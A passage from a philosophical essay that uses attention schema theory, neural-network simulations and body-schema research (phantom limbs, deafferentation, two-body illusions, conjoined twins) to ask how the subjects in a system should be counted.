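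The square carried information about the window even when the whole background was black and the agent hardly needed it. A researcher who looked only for a loss of performance would probably have missed this schema.

Under Piefke and colleagues' generous definition, the square contains an attention schema if it contains information about the state of attention. Their network could find the window's position 61 per cent of the time from the learned square and 40 per cent of the time from a square that moved at random, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. The random square was informative because it started in the same place as the window and moved down at the same rate. If any information about attention were enough, the scrambled agent would have a schema too. A better definition would also require the agent to keep the information up to date, or to use it successfully.

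None of these agents had a read-out, so the results are evidence about control and not about the number of subjects.

### Agents that manage without one

Other simulations have found smaller effects. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), teams of agents had to keep away from ghosts or clean a maze together. The paper compares five ways of arranging attention and an internal model, including a baseline with attention but no separate model. The arrangement closest to Graziano's theory did best, but only by "marginal advantages", and the paper calls its results preliminary. In a further variant, the network learned to predict its attention but could not use the prediction to change what it attended to. This variant was not among the best, which suggests that at least some of the benefit came from controlling attention and not just from learning to predict it.

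Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained transformers, the networks behind most current language models, with and without a schema to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Networks without a schema did about as well as those with one, both at this task and at learning a second sorting task. This does not prove that a schema makes no difference, and sorting clear pictures may not require much control of attention. Still, the networks without a separate schema selected the features they needed.

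The schema made a difference when one network had to judge another's attention. A "receiver" network had to tell a real record of a "sender" network's attention from a scrambled one:

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 81% | 71% |
| Sender without schema | 55% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. A schema therefore helped a network read another's attention, but it did much more to make the network's own attention readable. Farrell and Ziman suggest that a network that learns to predict itself becomes simpler and more regular. The design may also have contributed, because the schema networks set some of their attention scores to zero, which might have made their real records easier to recognise. Pairs of networks without schemas could cooperate in a joint colouring game, but less well, earning an average reward of 1.76, compared with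 1.91 for mixed pairs and 2.04 for pairs with schemas.

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module to transformers that summarises attention and changes it. The module takes the scores that determine what the network attends to, compresses them into codes from a limited set, and reconstructs the scores from those codes. The network then adds the reconstructed scores to the original ones. Saxena and colleagues treat the codes as attention schemas. They report that transformers with the module learned faster, classified more accurately, and performed well on noisy or unfamiliar data.

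These gains are improvements on transformers that already worked, and they do not show that the codes help by *describing* attention. Compression can remove noise whatever the compressed data are about. If the reconstruction were perfect, adding it would just double every score, which would concentrate attention without the network learning anything new about it. For example, if two items have scores of 2 and 1, a transformer gives the higher-scoring item about 73 per cent of the attention. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises that to about 88 per cent.

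### What we can infer from control

A system can therefore control its attention well without a schema, especially if its task is easy or its input shows where its attention is. This undermines an argument Graziano makes from the simulations. He writes that networks could control attention successfully "only when given an attention schema", and that the human brain must have one because it controls attention well. His claim about networks was fair for the 2021 agent, but later agents managed without a schema in some conditions. The human brain's success is evidence for a schema to the extent that human attention is hard to track. It probably is, so the argument makes a schema probable but doesn't prove that the brain has one.

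Poor control does not prove that a schema is absent either. In the earlier numerical loop, attention should be at 10, and each command corrects half the error the schema indicates. Suppose the schema is perfectly accurate but a distractor adds 4 after every command. Attention settles into a cycle in which each command lowers it from 18 to 14 and the distractor returns it to 18. The schema correctly describes the error, but the controller is too weak to eliminate it. Someone who is exhausted, or trying to read beside a car alarm, might be in this position and be well aware of it.

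To find a schema, we have to look for the description itself and find out what the system does with it. Piefke and colleagues did both when they decoded the window's position from the square and then scrambled the square. Even this test can mislead in an easy environment, where a system might have a schema but hardly use it. A better test would put the system where its attention is difficult to track and change the description in a specific way. If the square wrongly placed the window two columns to the left, for example, the agent should make a correction that suits that error.

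The same reasoning applies to ordinary transformers. They attend to parts of their input, but nobody designed any of their components as an attention schema. A large network might still learn one, as Piefke and colleagues' agent learned a schema that nobody had specified. We would have to look inside a particular network before classifying it as a controller without a schema and assigning it a count of zero for that reason.

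### Could every controller have an implicit schema?

A defender of the pair rule might say that controllers without schemas do not exist. On a broad reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem, any competent controller of attention has an implicit model of attention. The picture-sorting networks and the controller that suppresses motion above 10 per cent would then have attention schemas. Researchers would have missed them because they were looking for a separate component.

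If we accepted this reply, every competent controller would have a schema, and the pair rule would differ little from the controller rule. It would count a pair in every transformer that sorted pictures well, unless we again required a read-out. But an implicit model has nothing for a read-out to report.

Blindsight is a further problem for the reply. Attention improved the patient's performance with stimuli that the patient denied seeing. If competent attention to a stimulus guaranteed a schema that covered it, and such a schema were enough for a claim to awareness, the patient should have claimed to see the stimuli. The defender could answer that the patient's schema was implicit and so could not inform any report. But then the implicit schema makes no difference to whether the patient is aware of the stimulus, and a system with only that kind of schema would have no more basis for calling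 itself aware than a controller without a schema.

A more modest version of the reply is plausible. A controller that can learn may tend to develop an explicit schema when attention matters and is hard to track. Piefke and colleagues' agent did so, but it helped that the square was already the same size as the attention window and could move only in the same three directions. They plan to test whether an agent would develop a schema from less structured resources. If many kinds of agent did, skilful control in difficult conditions would be a good reason to look for a schema, and perhaps to expect one, but the count would still depend on the schema itself.

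A controller without a schema may also be part of a larger brain that has one. Suppose a woman's optic tectum turns her eyes towards sudden movements without using her attention schema. Under the combined condition, this controller does not belong to her pair, because it does not use the description that her other controller uses. It does not form a second pair either. Her schema can represent the controller's effect on her attention, just as it represents the effect of a ringing phone.

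## A schema without a controller

An attention schema that no controller uses could still inform the judgment "I am aware of the apple". A healthy person's schema both helps control attention and informs that judgment, so three unusual schemas are more useful for separating these roles. A *cut-off* schema tracks attention and informs reports but has lost its connection to the controller. An *idle* schema is still connected, but control is so easy that the schema makes no difference to it. An *empty* schema depicts attention that is not there.

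If a schema creates a subject by informing the judgment, each of these schemas creates one. But if a schema must also control attention to be an attention schema at all, the count depends on whether "control" means what the schema does now or what it evolved or learned to do.

| Schema | Judgment is enough | Control required, as a present role | Control required, as an evolved or learned function |
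|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 1 | 0 | 1 if it evolved or learned to steer attention, otherwise 0 |
| Idle | 1 | 1 if the ability to help is enough, otherwise 0 | 1 if it evolved or learned to steer attention, otherwise 0 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 if there is no attention to steer | 1 if it evolved or learned to steer attention, otherwise 0 |

### Cut off from control

In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) describe a machine made of three neural networks. Visual signals compete in network A until a few dominate. Network B builds a model of how A deploys its attention and sends signals back to help control A. Network C turns information from both into speech. Suppose an engineer cuts only the connection from B back to A. Distractions may then hold A's attention for longer, but B still registers them and C can still report them.

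In the earlier numerical loop, attention should be at 10. If a distractor moves it to 14, the cut-off schema correctly registers 14, but no command follows and attention stays there. Attention also ended at 14 in the loop whose schema missed the distraction, but that schema wrongly placed it at 10. It would be odd to say that only the inaccurate schema could support a judgment about attention, just because it was the one steering attention.

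Graziano and colleagues also describe models of attention that aren't used to control it. Someone in a coffee house sees a man looking at a doughnut, but she can guess that his attention is on the ex-girlfriend who has just walked in. If his phone rings, she can predict that it will hold his attention for at least half a second, even if he doesn't answer it. She is modelling his attention without controlling it. If control is not necessary for modelling someone else's attention, we need a reason to require it for modelling one's own.

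Graziano and colleagues do note that a person's model of her own attention, unlike her model of someone else's, is part of a closed loop and draws on richer information than the visible cues other people give. They suspect that the consciousness we attribute to others is therefore "a pale version" of the consciousness we attribute to ourselves. Cutting the loop might make a person's attribution to herself paler too. But a pale attribution of awareness is still an attribution, and B would still receive the richer information from A.

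*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* warns against automatically treating support for one step of a theory as support for the next. Evidence that a schema helps control attention is not yet evidence that the judgment depends on control. Cutting B's feedback could help test that dependence. If C's reports stayed as detailed and consistent as before, control would seem unnecessary for the judgment. If they deteriorated while B's model remained accurate, the control requirement would gain some support.

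### What keeps it a model of attention

A defender of the control requirement can reply that B no longer models attention once it is cut off. Graziano's 2024 paper gives a way to find out what a model in the brain represents. A scientist asks Bob to close his eyes and describe his body. Bob describes an appendage on his right shoulder, about a metre long, with a joint in the middle, and says when it is up or down. The scientist compares this description with Bob's right arm and concludes that it comes from a model of that arm.

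Graziano applies the same reasoning to the model behind claims of consciousness. Whatever that model represents must be able to affect neural activity, broadly resemble Bob's description, and change when the description changes. He argues that attention meets all three conditions. None of these conditions involves control, and network A's attention still meets them after B is cut off.

He treats usefulness as a separate matter. In the same paper, he imagines a brain that models how integrated its own information is, and he sees the model's unclear use as a point against the idea. That makes the model less likely to have evolved, but he doesn't say it would fail to be a model of integration.

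Many philosophers think causal contact, resemblance and covariation are not enough for representation. A schema that varies with attention may also vary with blood flow to the busiest parts of the brain, and we need a reason to say it represents one and not the other. Resemblance helps, since what Bob describes resembles attention more than blood flow, but resemblance is a matter of degree. A popular alternative appeals to function.

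Ruth Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, explains a thing's function by its history. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped. Millikan holds that what a representation is about depends on what must be true for its "consumers", the systems that use it, to do their jobs in the normal way. A controller that evolved to correct attention normally succeeds only if attention is where the schema places it, so the schema represents attention. If a woman's schema evolved for this purpose and an injury then cuts it off from its controller, its history doesn't change, and the count of subjects remains one.

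The read-out is also a consumer. If evolution favoured telling others what one is attending to, the schema could have the function of informing reports, whether or not it also had the function of helping control attention. Millikan's approach therefore supports a role for function in representation, but not a requirement that the function be control.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) requires that a representation's relation to the world help explain how the system achieves what it does. He allows functions to come from learning as well as from natural selection, so his account can be applied to artificial networks. Suppose one engineer trains B to help control A and then cuts the feedback, while another trains B from the start only to help C report accurately. The two machines could end up physically identical. If we require B to have a learned function of control,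 the first machine contains one subject and the second contains none.

Millikan accepts a similar consequence for people. She holds that a perfect physical duplicate of her that formed by accident would have no beliefs, because nothing in it would have a history of selection. By the same reasoning, the duplicate would have no attention schema, although it would say "I am aware of the apple" through the same mechanism as she does.

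For counting, the dependence on history is even harder to accept. Attention schema theory began as a theory of social cognition. In Graziano and colleagues' example, Abel attributes awareness to Bill because this is a useful model of Bill's attention, and he attributes awareness to himself in the same way. Suppose biologists discovered that the human schema evolved only because it helped people predict one another, and that its use in control was a by-product. If a schema had to have evolved for control, and learning could not give it that function instead, we would have to conclude that there had never been any human subjects. But a discovery about our ancestors shouldn't change how many subjects we count in a room when nothing about the people there has changed.

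### Connected but idle

A woman is looking at a painting in a silent room. Her attention is at 10, where she wants it, and her schema represents it as 10, so the controller's command is 0. If someone cut the connection from the schema at that moment, her attention would stay at 10. If control required actually making a difference to her attention, she would stop being a subject whenever concentrating became effortless and become one again when a ringing phone distracted her.

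The control requirement must therefore concern what the schema *could* do. But this makes the boundary between idle and cut-off schemas unclear. Suppose the engineer installs a switch between B and A instead of cutting the connection. If any distraction closes the switch, B can help whenever A needs it, and we would probably call them connected. If only the engineer can close it, B seems cut off. The switch might also close by itself after a minute of distraction, or after a day. A control requirement has to draw a line somewhere in this series, but the machine could give the same reports about its awareness in every case.

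An idle schema may also lack a learned function of control. On Shea's approach, whether it has one depends on whether the schema's information helped to explain the agent's success. The agent that Piefke and colleagues trained against an all-black background hardly needed its schema. It took only 222 rounds of training, compared with 5,797 for the agent trained with 50 per cent noise, so it may have learned the task mostly without the square's help. The woman's schema is different, because it presumably helped her on many harder occasions before she entered the silent room.

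### Attention that is not there

Graziano and Webb allow for awareness without attention if a brain mistakenly attaches its attention schema to something unattended, such as an apple that it represents but that has lost the competition for attention. S+A+V would then be complete, although one part of it would be false. They give two reasons to doubt that this happens.

One reason is that a brain may need attention to bind the parts of a representation together. If so, it may be unable to join an unattended apple to the attention schema. The other reason is that an unattended representation has a weak signal and little influence on behaviour, so the person probably couldn't report her awareness of the apple. They conclude that awareness without attention "seems less likely, but is not entirely ruled out".

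The difficulty of reporting matters if a subject is whatever can attribute awareness to itself. If the apple's signal is too weak to inform any judgment or report, it is unclear what it would mean in this theory for the person to be aware of the apple. The number of subjects is the same either way, because she is still aware of the things that won the competition, and one false attachment wouldn't add or remove a subject.

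The experiments behind the possibility are disputed. In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention*, by Fei-Fei Li and colleagues (2002), people performed a demanding task with letters at the centre of a screen while a photograph flashed to one side. They could judge whether the photograph contained an animal almost as well as when that was their only task. Leila Reddy and colleagues (2004, 2006) reported similar findings for judging whether a face was male or female and for identifying it. Li and colleagues claimed only a "near absence" of attention in their title, and *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues (2012), argues against interpreting such results as consciousness without attention, since the central task may leave some attention for the picture.

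Correct answers would not establish awareness in Graziano and Webb's sense, since people with blindsight can answer correctly about things they deny seeing. A convincing experiment would have to show that people reported seeing something that received no attention at all. Graziano and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was still "no clear evidence" of this.

The philosophers David Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro both objected that we are aware of things at the edge of our view while looking elsewhere, which might seem to be awareness without attention. Graziano replied in 2020 that this confuses attention with the direction of gaze. Attention can spread to the edge of vision while the eyes stay still, and when it doesn't, objects there tend to disappear from awareness. This is plausible, but if experimenters infer slight attention to an object just because someone is aware of it, no experiment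 could ever find awareness without attention. They need to measure attention independently, for example by how quickly people respond to a target in the same place. Graziano himself expects the schema to err most often in unusual states such as meditation, drug experiences and the edge of sleep.

A schema would be empty if the system had no attention for it to describe. Graziano describes a similar case, which he calls "hard illusionism". Bob's brain contains a model that depicts him as having conscious experience, but the model corresponds to nothing real. Perhaps he acquired it from his culture. Bob would talk just as he does now. Graziano thinks this is unlikely, because a model of nothing would waste energy and evolution should select against it, and because people in almost all cultures seem to have the model. These are good reasons to doubt that humans are like this, but they don't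 settle how to count a system that is. An engineer could build one by switching off network A and freezing B so that it always depicts attention on an apple. C might then keep reporting awareness of an apple for years.

Appealing to function helps most in explaining mistakes of this kind. In Millikan's example, a honeybee's dance still represents a place where there is supposed to be nectar even after the nectar has gone, because the dance is for guiding other bees to nectar. Similarly, a schema that evolved to track attention can be wrong about attention, just as the arm schema is wrong about the arm in a phantom limb. If a model represented only what it currently varied with, the frozen B would no longer represent A's attention, so we could not say that B was wrong about it.

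### Higher-order thoughts with no target

Philosophers have had a similar argument about higher-order theories. In Rosenthal's version, a person's mental state is conscious because she has a higher-order thought that she is in that state. But people can think about things that don't exist, so a woman might think she is seeing red when nothing in her visual system represents red.

Ned Block (2011), in *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct*, argues that such cases make the theory incoherent. The theory says that having a suitable higher-order thought is sufficient for having a conscious state, and that a state is conscious only if a suitable higher-order thought is about it. Suppose the woman's only higher-order thought is the one about seeing red. The first claim implies that she has a conscious state. But the sensation of red does not exist, and no further thought is about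 the higher-order thought itself, so the second claim implies that none of her states is conscious.

Block targets what he calls the ambitious kind of theory, which tries to explain experience itself. *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar he taught with David Carmel, describes the modest alternative. A modest theory explains only what it is for a state to be conscious in the sense that its owner is aware of it, and can allow that someone might experience a sensation without being aware of it.

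Rosenthal replies that consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her. The woman's conscious state is the one she seems to herself to be in, and that state may be "notional", existing only as the content of her thought. Josh Weisberg (2011) replies that Block relies on a notion of "what it is like" that higher-order theorists do not accept. For them, there is something it is like for the woman to see red simply because she is aware of herself as seeing red. On both replies, the missing sensation makes no difference to her experience.

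Lau and Brown, in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations*, argue that there is evidence for such experiences. They also point out that a higher-order theorist can't easily say that experience follows the first-order state when the two levels disagree, because that would, in a sense, abandon the higher-order approach.

Rosenthal has also discussed real cases, including dental patients who seem to feel pain although the relevant nerve is numb or dead. He suggests that they mistake fear and the vibration of the drill for pain. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* finds his treatment of this and other cases inadequate. Its main objection is explanatory rather than logical, because Rosenthal presents higher-order thoughts as part of an empirical theory. The objection would also be serious for an empty schema, because attention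 is supposed to explain why people claim awareness of one thing and not another. Without attention, something else must explain the pattern of their claims.

Graziano accepts that an attention schema is "a kind of higher-order thought", but Block's contradiction doesn't arise for attention schema theory in the same way. The contradiction depends on finding a *state* that is conscious, whereas the reconstruction of Graziano's theory counts *systems* that attribute awareness to themselves. A system with an empty schema attributes awareness to itself on a false basis, which is a mistake but not a contradiction. A defender of Rosenthal can reply similarly by treating consciousness as a property of the whole individual.

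The missing target is also different. It is the sensation of red for a higher-order thought about red, and attention for an attention schema. In Graziano and Webb's example, the visual system still represents the unattended apple, so that representation would be a candidate if someone insisted on finding a conscious state.

If a subject is a bundle of experiences, though, the dispute does affect the count. Extending Rosenthal's and Weisberg's replies to the case of an empty schema would give one subject, whose experience would be just as real without the attention. If Block is right, an empty schema is not enough for any experience. His view also allows experience in visual processing that no higher-order state describes, so the simpler of Graziano and Webb's two brains might experience its apple without any schema. We could then learn little about the number of bundles by counting schemas,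 with or without controllers.

### Which lone schemas count

If we count systems that attribute awareness to themselves, a cut-off schema and an idle schema should each yield one subject, because in both cases attention still updates the schema and the schema still informs the system's judgment that it is aware. The connection from the schema to the controller affects how well the system attends, but the system can make that judgment without it.

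The empty schema is harder, because its count of 1 under "Judgment is enough" in the table depends on the assumption that any model that informs the right judgment will do. Under the earlier argument, recorded messages don't count because an attribution must come from a description of the system's own attention. A schema that usually tracks attention and sometimes makes mistakes meets this condition, but a network frozen before it ever tracked anything does not, so it should add no subject. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, an AI that reported the contents of its attention schema would not be lying. The machine with the frozen network would not be lying either, but its report would be no more responsive to its attention than a recording.

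A network that tracked attention for years until the engineer switched A off this morning falls between these cases. It has the history of a working schema but is now connected as a recording would be. If the interruption were short and left the network ready to track attention again, it would be reasonable to go on counting one subject. If the loss were permanent, the case for counting one would weaken, and there may be no exact moment at which the number changed.

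Without a controller, we also need another way to tell whose attention a schema describes. Suppose a surgeon disconnects Beth's schema from her attention and connects it to Ann's. When Ann attends to a heron, Beth says "I am aware of something". If we ask Beth what colour it is, she can't answer, because the heron's representation has won the competition in Ann's brain and influences only Ann's memory and speech. Beth's schema describes a process of attention whose winning representations never reach her judgments, so the attention it describes is not hers. We can establish this without asking which controller uses the schema.

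## How body schemas are counted, and what carries over

The body schema provides another test of the counting rules. In his 2017 paper, Graziano says that he developed the idea of an attention schema by analogy with the body schema, and describes his theory as a kind of extension of it. Bodies are easier to study than attention because experimenters can see a limb, move it or numb it. If pairing models with controllers is a good way to count attention schemas, it should also give sensible totals for body schemas.

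### How a body schema guides a reach

To pick up a cup, a brain needs to know where the hand is, how long the arm is and how its joints bend. De Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021) point out in *What is the body schema?* that some of this information changes from moment to moment, while the length of an adult's arm may not have changed for ten years. On the standard account, which they adopt, the motor system uses the body schema first to work out which muscle commands would take the arm from where it is to the cup, and then to predict what those commands will do, so that it can adjust the movement early.

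Graziano and Webb describe a case in which something pushes the hand towards the cup and the body schema doesn't register the push. The hand is now 30 centimetres from the cup, but the schema places it 40 centimetres away, so the brain initiates a 40-centimetre reach and the hand may knock the cup over. If the arm is instead numb and out of sight, the schema is vague rather than wrong, and the brain has trouble even holding the arm still. It may use too little force, or so much that the arm overshoots.

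The body schema also informs what people say about themselves. Graziano imagines asking a robot with an apple in its hand about the state of its body. The robot answers from its body schema, including any errors the schema contains. The body schema is therefore used for both control and report, as the attention schema is in his theory.

### One schema or several

Researchers have never agreed that there is just one body schema. Vallar (2024), in *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*, recounts that Head and Holmes proposed two in 1911, an unconscious one for posture and a conscious one for locating sensations on the body. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of research on artificial limbs, finds proposals for between two and six kinds of body representation. Not all of these are body schemas in the present sense, since most researchers distinguish the body schema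 from the body image, which includes what a person consciously perceives and believes about her body.

An experiment that de Vignemont and colleagues describe shows why one model may not be enough. Vibrating the biceps tendon gave people the illusion that their arm was stretching out, but they still pointed to the hand's true position. Their brains apparently held two estimates of the same arm, one that they felt and another that guided their pointing.

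De Vignemont and colleagues also propose dividing the body schema into a *working* schema and a *protective* one. The working schema is used for acting on the world. It is centred on the hands and readily takes in tools. After people had used a long mechanical grabber, they reached with their bare hand as if their arm were longer. The protective schema covers the whole body and changes less, because someone who protected a poker as carefully as a finger could not use it to stir a fire. This schema can still be wrong, since people sometimes start protecting a rubber hand.

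If each of these models counts separately, an ordinary adult has at least two body schemas. But the two normally guide the same movements. For example, a man who reaches for the salt uses his working schema to get there and his protective schema to avoid the wine bottle. De Vignemont and colleagues suggest that each model also helps the brain construct the other. Under the combined condition developed earlier, loops belong to one pair if they strongly affect each other through a description they share. By that condition, this looks like one pair with a schema in two parts. De Vignemont and colleagues leave open whether the divisions they draw are real or merely conceptual.

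They also argue that a body schema both describes the body and directs it, with no separate step that translates the description into a command. If they are right, the schema does part of the controller's work, and counting schemas should usually give the same total as counting pairs.

### What joins the parts

To touch your foot with one hand and your face with the other, you have to coordinate several body parts, and your brain may have a local model of each. De Vignemont and colleagues consider two explanations of how these local models work together. There may be a global body schema that records how all the parts connect and adjusts the local models to fit. Or the body itself may coordinate the models, because its parts are joined, and moving one produces sensory feedback that constrains the models of the others.

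They lean slightly towards the simpler explanation, though they call the question open. No sense organ provides information about the body as a whole, so a global schema would have to get all its information about the body's structure from the local models it was supposed to coordinate. It is unclear what the global schema would then add.

If each person had a single global body schema, we could count one per person. Without one, we need a reason to count a model of the left hand and a model of the right hand as parts of the same schema. One possible reason is that the hands belong to one interlocked body.

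A creature that de Vignemont and colleagues call Scatty is a problem for this answer. Her body consists of two detached hands, which could grab an elephant's trunk and tail at the same time. The example is meant to show how much our joints and muscles limit what we can do. But suppose we add a single brain that steers both hands by radio and uses its estimates of their positions to pass a coin from one to the other. Although the hands are not physically connected, those estimates seem to form one body schema, because one controller uses them together.

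The table applies this standard to four harder cases. "Controllers" means controllers of movement, and part-models that one controller uses together count as one model.

| Case | Models | Controllers | Pairs | Physical bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a phantom hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man who has to steer his limbs by sight | 1, or 0 if a body schema can't be a conscious visual model | 1 | 1 or 0, as for models | 1 |
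| Volunteer who seems to own two bodies | 1, or 2 if each illusory body has a separate model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjoined twins who each control one side | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### Phantom limbs

Many people who lose a hand still feel it. *Pandora's Box*, a short medical column, describes a study in which researchers scanned three adults before an amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The brain's map of the missing limb was still there. The column points out that the researchers did not discuss whether these people felt a phantom limb, so a surviving map may not be enough for one.

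Phantoms in people who never had the limb are more surprising. Brugger, Kollias and colleagues (2000) note in *Beyond re-membering* that scientists have traditionally thought of a phantom as a body part that persists after the brain stops receiving signals from it. A limb that never existed can't persist. Some researchers doubt that such phantoms occur, and Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) complain that this doubt has kept others from asking about them. They estimate that roughly 10 per cent of people born without a limb have them. *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys with figures from 8 to 18 per cent.

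Brugger and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the brain of someone born without hands who had vivid phantoms of them, and this person felt a phantom hand move. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports a similar test on four people who were born without a limb and had no phantoms. Their stump muscles contracted, but they felt no phantom movement. The paper also notes that, unlike amputees with phantoms, Brugger's subject never felt twitches and often felt the movement only long after the pulse. It suggests that the pulses may have activated a different kind of representation.

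Experience also seems to affect how people represent their bodies. In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, people born without a limb were the least likely to dream of having an intact body. Among those who had lost a limb after birth, people who were older when they lost it dreamed of an intact body more often.

A phantom hand doesn't change any total in the table, because a body schema that wrongly includes a hand is still one schema. The rules disagree only if we count hand by hand. A woman who has lost her left hand and still feels it has one physical hand but models of two. Her brain may still send commands meant for the missing hand, in which case she also has two hand controllers. But only the right hand has a working loop, since the commands for the left hand have nothing to move.

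Whether the phantom hand's model and controller count as a pair depends on the same issue that cut-off and empty attention schemas raised. There is one pair if a pair must be able to steer something now, and two if it is enough that the model once learned to steer a hand. For someone born without the hand, the count can be two only if evolution gave the model its function, because the brain never had that hand to practise on.

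### Steering by sight

A few people lose their sense of touch and their sense of where their limbs are, although their muscles still work. Jonathan Cole and Jacques Paillard's chapter *Living without touch and peripheral information about body position and movement* (1995) is about such people. A man known as IW lost both senses from the neck down at 19. According to Bournemouth University, he needed months of intensive rehabilitation to learn to move again, by conscious effort and by watching his limbs.

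Sight can make up for much of this loss. In *Control of single-joint movements in deafferented patients*, two people with the loss turned their forearms about as accurately as other people when they could see what they were doing. *The perceptions of force and of movement* (1992) reports that a man without these senses could detect a 20-gram difference in a 200-gram weight if he could watch his hand and move his forearm. With his eyes shut, he could only tell 200 grams from 400.

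It is less clear whether a body schema guides such a man. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, report Gallagher and Cole's suggestion that IW partly replaces his body schema with his body image, the conscious representation other people use mainly for describing themselves. De Vignemont and colleagues require a body schema to have a format the motor system can use directly. If IW has to reason consciously from what he sees to what he should do, his model may not meet that requirement.

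Miall and colleagues compared IW with KS, a woman born without touch or position sense. Each had a control group of seven people of about the same age. In one task, participants looked at 15 photographs of their own hand, 14 of them squashed by up to 35 per cent, and chose the one whose shape seemed right. The correct choice scored 1. The controls chose slightly wide, short hands, averaging 0.95. For their non-dominant hands, IW scored 1.02 and KS scored 1.12, and KS's score differed significantly from that of her controls. Overall, Miall and colleagues concluded that IW knew the shape of his hands better than KS did.

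Another task was more relevant to the body schema, because it tested a process that people don't control consciously. People usually detect a target faster when it appears near their hands. IW showed no such effect, but KS's reaction times did depend on the target's location, though only when she could see her hands. Miall and colleagues suggest that IW's illness left him with no unconscious awareness of his body, while KS, who never had the missing senses, may have developed a partial replacement based on sight. The study included only one person with each condition, and KS and IW also differed in age and in how much they used their hands.

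If a body schema must be unconscious and directly usable by the motor system, KS may have one and IW may not. Counting by models or by pairs would then give zero for IW, although he can walk across a room. But the pair rule defines a model by what it does, and IW's visual model does much of what a body schema does. It registers where his arm is, and he uses it to decide where to move the arm next. By that definition he has one pair, whose loop runs through his eyes. His case therefore favours defining a schema by its role rather than by its format or the sense that supplies it.

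### Owning two bodies

In *Duplication of the bodily self*, Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues (2020) made people feel that they had two bodies. The participants wore video goggles and lay on a bed. When they looked down towards their feet, they saw two identical bodies side by side in place of their own. On the screen, a ball on a stick stroked both bodies while an experimenter stroked the participant's real body in the same places. In the control condition, the touches on the screen came one second late.

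In the first experiment, 20 people rated statements such as "I felt as if I had two bodies" from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The average for the statements about having two bodies was 1.4 when the touches on both bodies matched and −1.6 when the touches on both lagged. When only one body's touches matched, people felt they owned that body and disagreed that they owned two.

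In the second experiment, a saw slid over the legs of one of the bodies, and the researchers measured the rise in the participants' skin conductance, a sign of stress. With matching touches, the average response on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.21 for the left body and 0.20 for the right, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 with delayed touches.

The third experiment, with 30 people, tested whether participants felt they owned both bodies at once or switched quickly between them. When touches matched on one body and lagged on the other, the response to a threat was 0.24 for the matching body and 0.13 for the lagging one. If people switched evenly between the bodies when touches matched on both, the response to a threat to either should be about halfway between those figures, near 0.19. It was 0.25, which favours owning both at once, although a gap of 0.06 is small for an experiment of this size.

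Making people feel that they were in two places was much harder. In the fourth experiment, Guterstam and colleagues split the view so that one body lay in the testing room and the other in the corridor outside. People still felt that they owned both bodies, but they did not reliably feel present in both places, and some remarked that the room looked weird. In most conditions of a fifth experiment, the viewpoint moved every 20 seconds between bodies in different parts of a room. People then rated the feeling of being in two places at once as mildly positive, between 0.6 and 0.8. Guterstam and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, since participants may have felt present in one place at a time and combined the episodes when they answered.

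Guterstam and colleagues think the brain forms two coherent representations, each of a body from about the chest down. That could mean two models, or one model with two bodies in it. It could also mean that the protective schema covers two bodies while the working schema still covers one, since the experiment used a saw to test how people reacted to danger, not how they moved. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a recent review, distinguishes the feeling that a body is one's own from the body schema, and a tool can change the schema without feeling like part of the body.

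The participants couldn't move the bodies on the screen, so the illusion supplied no second controller or loop. Counting pairs of schema and controller therefore gives one. A bodily version of the self rule, which counts the bodies a brain depicts as its own, gives two. That would be a poor way to count bodies, let alone people, because the participant had one body throughout and knew it. Her report also referred to a single owner, "I". If a brain can depict two bodies without there being a second subject, an attention schema that depicts two attentions should not add a second subject either.

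Guterstam and colleagues ask whether a person could independently control two bodies at once, and whether limits on attention would prevent it. An experiment testing this would be more informative about pairs. If one set of estimates guided both bodies, there would be one pair. If each body had its own estimates and commands, and an error about one never affected the other, we would have some reason to count two motor pairs in a single person.

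### One body and two brains

Some conjoined twins, such as the Americans Abby and Brittany Hensel, have separate heads and brains but share most of their body below the neck. To keep the case simple, suppose that one twin feels and moves only the left side and the other only the right, and that no nerves carry signals between their brains.

Conjoined twins who each control one leg must coordinate their steps to walk. Each twin presumably has a detailed model of her own leg and at least a rough model of her sister's, because ignoring her sister's leg could topple them both. There are then two partly overlapping models and two controllers. The twins' movements strongly affect each other, but each controller uses the model in its own brain, so counting pairs of model and controller gives two. Counting physical bodies gives one, because the twins have one continuous skin.

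The twins' case also bears on what joins part-models into one schema. The twins' legs constrain each other much as anyone's legs do. If an interlocked body were enough to join local models, the twins would have a single body schema spread across two brains, and neither twin could use all of it. De Vignemont and colleagues do not claim that it is enough, since they are explaining how movements fit together, not how to count schemas. But together with Scatty, the twins suggest that an interlocked body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a single schema, and that use by a common controller matters more.

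In principle, experimenters could also test how much of the body each twin's protective schema covers by threatening the right foot on a screen, as in the saw experiment, and measuring the left twin's response. The result would need careful interpretation, because people also react when someone else is in danger.

### Where the analogy stops

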